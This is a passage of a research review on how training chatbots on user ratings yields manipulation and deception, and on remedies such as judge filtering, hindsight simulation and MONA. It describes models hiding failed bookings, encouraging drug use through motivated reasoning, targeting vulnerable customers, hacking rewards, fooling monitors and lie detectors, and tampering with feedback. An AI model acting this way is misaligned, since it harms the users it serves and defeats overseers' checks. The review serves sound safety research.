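Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied how training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

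In another experiment, closer to the remedy that Williams and colleagues tried, they trained models to write insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat, with prompts from HH-RLHF. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost entirely safe on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as code.

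These models learned from bad examples that the researchers supplied, not from user feedback. Adding safety data often lowered the rate of bad answers, even when the cue was present. But the experiments show that a model can learn good behaviour for ordinary conversations without losing the bad behaviour it has learned for others.

### Filtering conversations with a judge

The second remedy relied on the fact that an outsider can often see when a chatbot doesn't deserve its high rating. Anyone who read the advice to the pharmacist about taking medicine from work would reject it as a good example, however much she liked it. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and veto the harmful ones. They tried four versions:

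- The plain version asked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, and the researchers discarded every conversation that got a yes.
- The constitution version asked for the same decision but gave the judge a long list of principles on matters such as honesty, privacy, stereotypes and medical advice.
- The 5-point version asked how harmful the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the possible answers as they had for the users' ratings, and discarded conversations that scored above 2.
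- The negative-training version used the plain prompt but kept the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples, so that training pushed the model away from them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. The 5-point scale and negative training each had advantages, but combining them did not add those advantages together.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user wanted to fly to Bali but was worried about mischievous monkeys, and the flight search failed. A chatbot trained with the filter planned to acknowledge the worry and suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Its plan did not mention the failed search. Williams and colleagues consider this steering harder to detect than a lie about a booking,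 because users who were lied to would probably discover eventually that they had no ticket.

This result surprised them because the judge could see the failed call to the booking tool, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. They had expected filtering to fail in booking assistance only if the judge could not see the failed call.

Williams and colleagues investigated the failure and found different problems in different environments. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge often missed subtle steering, so many of the conversations that passed were still harmful. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge worked well, and the conversations that passed were much less harmful than the model's typical output. The model still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. They conclude that it learned this from borderline cases the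 judge had classed as harmless.

An example with invented ratings shows how this could happen. Suppose a gambler rates a firm warning 2, a sympathetic but noncommittal reply 5, and outright encouragement 9. A perfect filter removes the encouragement, but the user's ratings still determine which of the remaining conversations count as good, so training favours the noncommittal reply over the warning. This moves the model a step towards encouragement. If the researchers discard the rejected conversations, nothing in the update discourages it from going further. In most environments the judge ended up rejecting a large share of the conversations, which fits this account, since the model kept producing replies that the filter had kept out of its training.

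Negative training penalises replies that go too far, so in principle it should fix this. But it can only penalise what the judge detects, and it leaves the model with an incentive to produce replies that are only just permitted.

### Would a stronger judge help?

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a stronger judge might have done better. *RLSR* (2025) offers some support for this. In its experiments, language models trained on formal reasoning tasks using rewards from other language models. The models in training quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but GPT-4o largely resisted.

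Work on *reward hacking*, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, provides similar evidence. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that more accurate monitors led to less reward hacking, but that realistic monitors did worse than expected from the trend for idealised ones. Simple tricks fooled language-model judges, such as a comment or a printed message that made the cheating look innocent. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples may therefore overstate how well it will work in training, where the model keeps finding new replies and is rewarded for the bad ones the judge misses.

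*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studies a different kind of filter, a lie detector. Training with one can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. When the researchers examined one example by hand, their detector responded mostly to whether a statement was true. But it also relied somewhat on irrelevant cues, and they could write a statement that fooled it.

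A better judge, then, would probably have caught more of the manipulation. It is unclear how much more, because none of these experiments repeated the filtering in conversations like those of Williams and colleagues. A judge can check a calculation against the right answer, but whether advice is manipulative often depends on what it emphasises and leaves out.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

If training cannot reliably prevent the behaviour, a developer might still hope to notice it before release. Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on their trained models:

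- A sycophancy test with 1,070 quiz questions measured how much the model's accuracy changed when the user hinted at a right or wrong answer.
- A second sycophancy test asked for feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, and measured whether the feedback became more positive when, for example, the user claimed to have written the piece.
- A toxicity test gave the model 400 unfinished sentences to complete 25 times each, and an automated tool scored the results.

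Training on user feedback often had no effect on standard evaluation scores, even when every user was gameable. The therapy model trained with only 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. Extra safety data did not reduce the models' harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it made them look less harmful on these tests, sometimes even better than the original, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

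The behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to other environments, so its link to the training conversations is at most part of the reason the tests missed it. The tests also measure things other than manipulation. A model can answer quiz questions accurately and finish sentences politely while telling a dependent user to go on gambling.

Reading a random sample of conversations can also miss the manipulation, because harmful conversations may be rare. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that the chatbot misbehaves with 90% of them and with nobody else. Then 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of conversations are harmful, and the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none is 0.982⁵⁰, or about 40%. An auditor would have to read 165 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one, and might then dismiss it as a stray error. If the auditor knew which users were gameable,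 reading conversations with two of them would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful one.

An automated judge can check far more conversations, but false alarms become a problem. Of 10,000 such conversations, 180 are harmful. A judge that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce 162 correct alarms and 491 false ones.

Williams and colleagues found that language models could separate harmful from harmless conversations fairly well in therapy talk and political questions, but often could not in the other two environments. The check also has to use conversations like those in training, because others may lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. They point out that only the developer can run this check, whereas anyone with access to the model can run a standard benchmark.

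### What the model's reasoning reveals

Some developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues tried this with a chatbot trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of the users were gameable. They asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before each reply, which it had not done during training.

The chatbot's reasoning justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, usually by appealing to the user's own good, and almost never led to a different response. When the notes described the restaurant owner as dependent, the chatbot reasoned that methamphetamine was the only way for him to keep his job, and that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, by analogy with people who argue for a conclusion they already favour.

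The researchers also tried to write a prompt that ruled out such a justification. The notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and that he had always opposed taking it. Only one of 20 replies advised him against it. Yet when the researchers asked the chatbot whether recommending substance use is ever excusable, it said no. Asking the chatbot about its principles would therefore have been as uninformative as the benchmarks.

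These examples come from a qualitative analysis, so they are weak evidence of how often such reasoning occurs. The chatbot's reasoning was shallow unless the researchers used an extreme prompt to make it question its motives again and again. The traces are consistent with deliberate manipulation but do not establish it, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

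Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested how motivated reasoning affects a judge. They trained Llama 3 8B in five settings, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring risky options, and gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and produced more strained arguments that its answers satisfied them.

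The judge was an untrained copy of the same model. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged an answer shown alone but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning misled a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, much less often, in at most 2 of 60 cases. So access to a model's reasoning can make a weak judge worse. This matters because, as Howe and Carroll note, companies usually monitor their models with much smaller ones to save time and money.

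Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. They also rewarded the unwanted behaviour throughout training and left open whether a model would learn to reason this way only with the users who reward it.

### Can newer evaluations detect targeting?

More recent evaluations test for manipulation directly. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models in multi-turn conversations, with GPT-4o playing the user and a second copy of GPT-4o judging the result. Such a test can expose a chatbot that exploits a small minority of users only if some simulated users resemble that minority.

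Zaman and colleagues found that rankings of models barely agreed from one environment to the next, and that the causes of manipulation differed too. Instructions and incentives mattered most when models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when they could gain by misrepresenting a fact. A test that varies only one of these factors can easily miss manipulation that depends on another.

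A judge may also need to know who the user is. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), health and finance professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model rated the safety of the same advice with and without the profile. For highly vulnerable people, the rating dropped from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. Including more personal details in the user's question did not fully remove this difference. The results suggest that a judge who sees only the advice will miss harm that depends on the person receiving it. However, the advice came from ordinary commercial models, not models trained to manipulate, and the researchers did not validate the ratings against a large set of human judgements.

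In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly for targeting. They first asked each of 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher from an airline. They then told each model to act as a company's assistant and promote the option it had not chosen. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."

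The researchers counted how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. Their measure of targeting is a difference between two differences:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, other customers)

Subtracting the second difference removes any general increase in pushiness. Across the nine open-source models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these two vulnerabilities. But GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less with customers who had them than with those who did not, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's option at all. A test with paired users can therefore detect targeting and show that some models avoid it.

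Manipulation is harder to detect in a single conversation. Jiang and colleagues asked language models to distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Without special training, the best of them were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models trained on thousands of labelled replies reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message.

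These detectors missed more exploitation among vulnerable customers than among others, possibly because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles. They also did worse on a kind of vulnerability absent from their training. In that case, they ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary one 73% of the time, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering every kind.

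The study measured what the assistants wrote, not whether customers followed their suggestions. Jiang and colleagues point to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success in experiments with 10,101 participants.

The assistants also got their goal from an operator, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on a chatbot that had learned to target users through training on their ratings. Such a chatbot might be harder to catch, because the detectors look for replies that turn the customer's situation into an argument, and a chatbot that exploits users who like red doesn't need to mention the colour. Paired messages could still expose it if the auditor thought to vary the user's favourite colour.

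## Does asking for feedback after a simulated outcome reduce deception?

Asking for feedback after a simulated outcome does reduce deception, at least for simple false claims about products. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from simulated customers. When the customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, the chatbots learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customers learned how their purchase had turned out before giving feedback, the chatbots' advice became much more truthful. People who later tried two of the chatbots were also better off with the one trained this way. However, learning the outcome also gave the simulated customers facts they had been missing, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those facts from the effect of shielding the feedback from the chatbot's influence.

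Like the filters that Williams and colleagues tried, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) keeps the user's feedback as the reward, but it changes how much the user knows when giving it. Chatbots usually learn from *immediate feedback*, a rating the user gives at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences. *Hindsight simulation* shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. A model generates these outcomes because real ones can take a long time to arrive, and exposing people to bad ones for the sake of training would be hard to justify.

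### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues treat immediate feedback as a forecast. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice about TVs has not yet watched the TV, so the rating depends partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the advice shaped that expectation. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making people too optimistic, and people who act on that optimism end up worse off.

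To make this precise, write z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation and s for the true state of the world, including the features of each product. Write EU(s, z) for the utility the customer can expect if the world is s and they act as someone in state z would. Then

foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the customer's belief after the conversation

hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from a simulator's belief, which does not depend on the conversation

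The simulator is a *world model*, which predicts what will happen, and it can be an ordinary language model. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt to keep its belief independent of what was said.

An invented example shows the difference between immediate and hindsight feedback. Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution and none of the TVs on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot says that option A has 8K resolution, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true. Buying A then has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An honest answer would lead to no purchase and a value of 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. A simulator with access to A's real resolution gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1, so hindsight feedback favours the honest answer.

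The simulator doesn't need to be certain that A lacks 8K resolution. If it gives A a 30% chance of having it, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than buying nothing. If it mistakenly gave A a chance above 50%, the lie would be rewarded. Even then, once the customer had decided to buy, a more convincing lie wouldn't increase the reward, because the customer's confidence no longer affects the forecast.

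The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they buy. Training needs to keep this effect, since a lie scores badly only if the customer acts on it. Hindsight simulation is therefore narrower than a path-specific objective that treats all the customer's beliefs as a delicate state. It blocks only the path from what the chatbot says to how well the customer expects a given choice to turn out.

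### The simulated shop

Each shopping scenario has ten items, such as TVs or dishwashers, each with eight features and a price. The customer chooses among three of them and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot's prompt lists the features of the three options, but the customer can learn about them only by asking. In some scenarios the customer can see the prices, and in others they have to ask for those too. The chatbot's information sometimes has gaps, such as "resolution not specified", which give it an opportunity to bluff.

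Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the chatbots, plays the customer. Liang and colleagues collected the training data as follows:

1. The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops that sell the same three options.
2. The customer decides whether to buy option A, B or C or nothing at all. The model reasons in writing first, and the researchers then take the answer to which it gives the highest probability.
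3. The customer learns something about the outcome, such as whether the TV has 8K resolution. Training on immediate feedback skips this step.
4. The customer picks the shop whose service was more satisfactory.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices.

Step 3 had two versions, which gave different amounts of information. *Partial hindsight* gives limited information about the outcome, much as a real purchase would, and doesn't cover all the items the customer didn't buy. *Oracle hindsight* gives complete information.

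Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 10,000 for training and the rest for validation, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 scenarios. They trained the chatbots with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. PPO, the usual RLHF method, uses a reward model to score the chatbot's new replies. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to favour the preferred conversations, without a reward model or new replies.

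True utility follows a fixed rule that the chatbot never sees:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying an item without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying an item with the feature scores 1 if the customer has no preference about price. Otherwise it scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

If two TVs have 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, a price-conscious customer who buys the dearer one gets 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

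The version that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 also covers chatbots that recommend restaurants and advise people on online courses. As in the shopping task, a user asks for advice and then acts on it. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight simulation substantially improved on training with immediate feedback across the three tasks.

### High ratings and bad purchases

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Customers rated the service from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between −1 and 1, the same range as true utility. The last column is the rating minus true utility. The oracle figures come from the January 2025 version of Liang and colleagues' paper, and the result with the assistant's own model as simulator comes from their later revision.

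| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
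| SimPO | Immediate | 0.94 | −0.49 | 1.43 |
| SimPO | Partial hindsight | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

A rating of 0.97 is equivalent to 4.94 out of 5, so customers were very satisfied with the chatbot that served them worst, and a shop that chose its chatbot by ratings alone would pick the wrong one. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Ratings rose steadily and utility fell during training on immediate feedback, whereas both rose during training with hindsight.

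In one scenario, none of the three TVs had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed options A and C did, and the customer bought A for $1,021. The one trained with partial hindsight said no option met the requirement, and the customer bought nothing. In another scenario, the chatbots had no information on whether the cheapest TV could play 3D films. The one trained on immediate feedback said it could, while the one trained with partial hindsight said the information was missing and recommended the cheaper of the two TVs that certainly could.

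PPO did more harm than DPO when feedback was immediate, and the difference was statistically significant. One likely reason is that under PPO the model keeps generating new replies and being rewarded for them, so it has more chances to find claims that please the customer. With partial hindsight, utility was 0.18 with both methods. The pattern was similar for Llama-3-8B.

This comparison meets most of the requirements for a direct test. Both kinds of training used the same starting model, simulated customer and amount of data, and the chatbot trained without hindsight did misbehave. To check how closely the simulated customer resembled real ones, the researchers asked 30 people to compare the two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority's choice matched the model's every time, and the model's purchase decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though.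 If the true rate of agreement were only 74%, all ten would still match about 5% of the time. A majority vote also hides how much individual people disagreed.

### Truthfulness on other tests

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. For each question, the chatbot chose between one true and one false answer. Although the chatbots had trained only on shopping conversations, those trained with hindsight feedback did better than the original models, and those trained on immediate feedback did worse. This held for both Llama models under both PPO and DPO.

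The July 2026 version adds HaluEval, a benchmark for invented facts, and TrustLLM, a broader set of trustworthiness tests. Liang and colleagues report that the harm from immediate feedback persisted on these benchmarks and that hindsight training consistently beat the baselines.

These results contrast with those of Williams and colleagues, whose manipulative chatbots often looked normal on standard tests. A plausible explanation is that the shopping chatbots learned to make false statements in general, which a test of truthfulness can detect, whereas the therapy chatbots learned to give harmful encouragement to particular users. The transfer suggests that hindsight training taught more than facts about TVs, but it is weaker evidence that insulation was responsible, because any training signal that rewarded accurate product descriptions might have had the same effect.

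### What happened with real people

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States to shop with one of two chatbots. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten scenarios from the test set.

The researchers told each participant what the product had to include. Participants could ask about that feature or the price, and received replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought something or left, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing more. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was the share of returns.

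| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. Afterwards, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed. On the −1 to 1 scale, the later ratings were −0.18 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.36 for the other, close to their true utilities of −0.16 and 0.43. The average ratings therefore reflected how well the chatbots had served people only after people knew the outcome.

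Across ten scenarios, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims 80% of the time, and the chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome made none. With only ten scenarios, observing no false claims would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

The reported p-values for utility and the later ratings were around 4 × 10⁻⁸, so chance alone would very rarely produce such large differences. However, the p-value for utility results from treating all 200 people as independent. They were not fully independent, because people in the same scenario chose among the same products and read replies from the same prepared set. The study measured 200 people's reactions but compared the chatbots' honesty in only ten scenarios. The hindsight chatbot did better in most of these scenarios, so the direction of the result seems sound, but the p-values overstate the certainty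 that it would hold for other products.

The participants also had no personal stake in the purchase. They were assigned a requirement, spent none of their own money and were paid $1.10 for about five minutes' work. Someone spending $1,000 might check the chatbot's claims elsewhere, or be much angrier if they discovered a lie.

The first row of the table also makes the case against immediate feedback less clear. The simulated customers gave Llama-2's misleading chatbots nearly full marks, but people gave the misleading Llama-3 chatbot only 3.74, and its lead of 0.05 over the honest one could easily be chance. If people rate honest and dishonest service so similarly, training on their ratings might reward lying less strongly than the simulation did, but it would also do little to discourage it. The ten-scenario check supports the simulated customer's choices between two shops, but doesn't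 show that people would give the same ratings on a five-point scale.

### The bound on a shortened future

A simulation has to stop somewhere, so some of the consequences will always be missing. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort the comparison between two chatbots. Let N be the number of simulated steps after the conversation, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If every reward lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, the difference in utility measured over N steps is within

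γ^(N+1) × (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

of the difference over an unlimited future.

The proof adds up the largest possible differences between the two chatbots' rewards over the steps that the simulation omits. At each of these steps, the rewards can differ by at most the whole reward range, and the difference at step t has weight γ^t. The weights from step N+1 onward sum to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

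With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 6.3 at N = 10 and 0.09 at N = 50. The largest possible difference between two chatbots over an unlimited future is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so ten steps can miss nearly a third of it.

A second result applies this to feedback. It assumes an evaluator who sometimes picks the worse of two outcomes, but does so less often the more they differ. Suppose the true difference is 1 and an evaluator who could see the whole future would pick the better chatbot 73% of the time. For an evaluator who sees only 50 steps, the theorem puts this probability between 71% and 75%. For one who sees only ten, the range is 0.5% to 99.9%, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

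The bound compares a short stretch of accurate outcomes with an unlimited one. It assumes that the person can correctly assess the rewards so far, and it does not limit the error of a simulator that gets the outcome wrong. Making such a simulation longer doesn't correct the mistake, and errors might accumulate. The bound is also barely relevant to the shopping results, where customers learn almost everything that matters in one step.

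### Does the outcome have to be accurate?

The revised version by Liang and colleagues makes the stronger claim that hindsight works even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They argue that the simulator may be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate it.

This argument seems right but incomplete, because a chatbot can exploit a simulator's mistake without causing it. Suppose the simulator wrongly assumes that expensive TVs always have 8K resolution. A chatbot that steers customers towards expensive TVs would get good feedback, even though most of those customers would be disappointed in reality. Training would find this strategy by trying different recommendations. The argument also requires the simulator to stay fixed. If training changed the simulator along with the chatbot, it could favour a model that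 made its own advice look good by predicting favourable outcomes.

The main results probably show what happens when the simulated outcome is correct, so the experiment gives some evidence about imperfect simulators, but less than the word "simulated" suggests. In the January 2025 description, the system gives customers "ground truth information" about the outcome. The later version describes a world model that simulates the outcome, but reports the same utility of 0.18 for PPO with partial hindsight.

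A more relevant test used the assistant's own model as the simulator. Utility was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 in the main experiment but far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback, so the method did not depend on a much stronger simulator. But the shopping task is easy to simulate. The chatbot's prompt lists most of the product's features, and a simulator with the same list would only have to look up whether the TV had 8K resolution. Predicting whether someone will enjoy a course or regret a career change would be much harder.

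Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as AI systems get better at predicting the world, because it relies on the simulator's capabilities and does not need the simulator to be aligned with human values. The result with the assistant's own model gives this view some support, but testing it would require outcomes that the simulator often gets wrong and a measure of whether the chatbot learns to exploit those errors.

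### How much influence is left?

Hindsight simulation only partly insulates evaluation from the chatbot's influence. The chatbot cannot change the simulated result of a given purchase, but it can still affect the person who judges that result. For example, learning that a TV has the right resolution does not undo the effects of flattery. The project page for *RLHS* lists both emotions and beliefs as things a chatbot might manipulate to raise its reward.

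The evaluator rereads both conversations and then chooses the shop whose *service* was more satisfactory. When both shops lead to the same outcome, the choice can depend only on the conversations. Such ties may be common, because the customer usually learns only whether the product met one requirement. A chatbot that charmed customers into thinking well of it would still win these ties.

Partial hindsight also fails to penalise lies that the outcome does not expose. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see prices. Option A had adjustable racks and cost $950, option B also had them and cost $770, and option C cost $584, but the chatbots had no information about its racks. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The one trained with partial hindsight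 falsely called A the only suitable option, and the customer bought A.

Liang and colleagues describe the hindsight chatbot as withholding information, but its claim about A was false. The customer paid $180 more than necessary, for a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81. Partial hindsight would have confirmed only that the new dishwasher had adjustable racks, while oracle hindsight could have revealed the cheaper alternative. Utility rose only from 0.18 with partial hindsight to 0.24 with oracle hindsight under PPO, and to 0.23 under DPO, which suggests that such cases reduced customers' utility relatively little in this task.

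The same gap could matter more when a chatbot talks someone out of acting. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable. Hindsight feedback should expose lies like those told by Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, because the simulated user would arrive at the airport without a ticket. It is less likely to expose the subtler steering that replaced those lies, because a user who decided not to travel would never discover that the flight search had failed.

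Changes in preferences are a more basic problem. Liang and colleagues explicitly treat a person's preferences as constant. Their method is meant to keep a chatbot from being rewarded for distorting a person's expectations, but it offers no protection against a chatbot that changes the person's preferences. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist by the time he sees the simulated outcome, he will sincerely approve of it. Collecting the rating in hindsight could even make the problem worse, because the change has had time to take effect.

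Something similar could happen in Williams and colleagues' action advice environment, where users who try smoking or gambling report that they enjoyed it. After a short simulation, a satisfied user would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. After a longer one, the user might give a lower rating, but only if the simulator predicted debt or illness and the user still cared about avoiding them. Liang and colleagues did not test either situation. They suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to each user's preferences, risk tolerance and expertise. This would make the feedback more relevant, but the designers would still have to decide whether to use the user's preferences from before or after the conversation.

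### Hindsight or missing facts?

A simpler explanation for the shopping results is that the customers lacked information and hindsight supplied it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF can lead to deception when human evaluators see only part of what happened. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, explains their definition of deception in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024). Compared with the best possible policy, a deceptive one makes people overestimate how well things are going and makes the system's behaviour look better to them.

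The shopping chatbots fit both conditions. Falsely claiming that a TV has 8K resolution makes the customer overestimate the TV, and it looks like better service than admitting that no option is suitable. This explanation does not require the customer to mispredict anything, because the TV's resolution was already fixed during the conversation and the customer just couldn't see it.

Liang and colleagues argue that the two problems are different. In their reading, Lang and colleagues consider only the benefit a user gets during the interaction, while hindsight simulation follows the user's later decisions and their consequences. The theoretical distinction is real, because a person can know every current fact about a course and still be talked into an unrealistic forecast of how much they will enjoy it. But the shopping task doesn't test that distinction, because its customers make mistakes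 when they believe false statements about products.

None of the training conditions separates the two explanations. Partial and oracle hindsight differ in how much the customer learns, but both give the information after the decision. Hiding or showing the price changes what the customer can see during the conversation, but the required feature stays hidden in every scenario. A useful control would show the evaluator the products' true features straight after the conversation, without simulating an outcome. If this made the chatbot as honest as hindsight training does, the evaluator's access to those facts would be enough to explain the improvement. That seems quite likely in the shop, since an evaluator with a specification sheet would spot the false claims.

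The opposite control would insulate the feedback from the chatbot's influence without making it more accurate. Suppose the simulator ignored both the conversation and the catalogue and gave every TV a one-in-three chance of having 8K resolution. Any purchase would then be worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, whether or not the chatbot had told the truth. This would remove the reward for lying to sell a TV, but also the reward for recommending a suitable one, so the chatbot would score highest by talking every customer out of buying. It would need accurate outcomes to learn to be useful.

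A task that tested the claim about influenced forecasts would give every evaluator all the current facts and leave only the future uncertain. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback could then gain by making people too hopeful, and researchers could compare it with one trained on simulated outcomes. The course adviser task, for example, could show the fees, syllabus and completion rates from the start and leave only the student's eventual satisfaction to predict.

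## Do language models behave better when reward ignores the later effects of their actions?

In small experiments, language models behave better when reward ignores the later effects of their actions, as long as the misbehaviour takes more than one step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on two-step tasks where the first step could make it easier to score well on the second. The models learned to exploit this under ordinary training, but not when the first step earned no credit for the second. The method doesn't help when a single action misleads the evaluator, as a flattering answer does. It would have made no difference in Williams and colleagues' therapy-talk experiment, where every conversation lasted one turn and the user's rating was the only reward.

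Hindsight simulation gives the evaluator more information about what an action led to. In MONA and its main predecessor, decoupled approval, the evaluator instead judges how good an action looks in advance, and what happens afterwards is not supposed to affect the score.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* how to train an agent that can interfere with every channel through which people give it feedback. One of their examples is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and so gains by making the user easier to satisfy. Their experiments used game-playing networks, not language models.

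Their agents learn from *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences. Because the judgement already takes the future into account, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now. But it could still gain from an action that corrupts its own score, and decoupling is meant to remove that gain:

1. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
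2. It carries out the first action.
3. The supervisor scores the second action, called the *query*.
4. The training update makes the query more or less likely, depending on its score.

In the smallest test, the agent can take a good action, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent scored on the action it takes gets 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the score for either query. A query about the good action then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and a query about tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5, so the good action still scores higher.

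Decoupling only works if tampering raises the score of every query equally. Uesato and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to tamper under that assumption, but they think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, since some actions specifically raise their own scores. For example, Bob's conversion raises only his ratings of conspiracy content, so a decoupled recommender would still learn to show him more of it.

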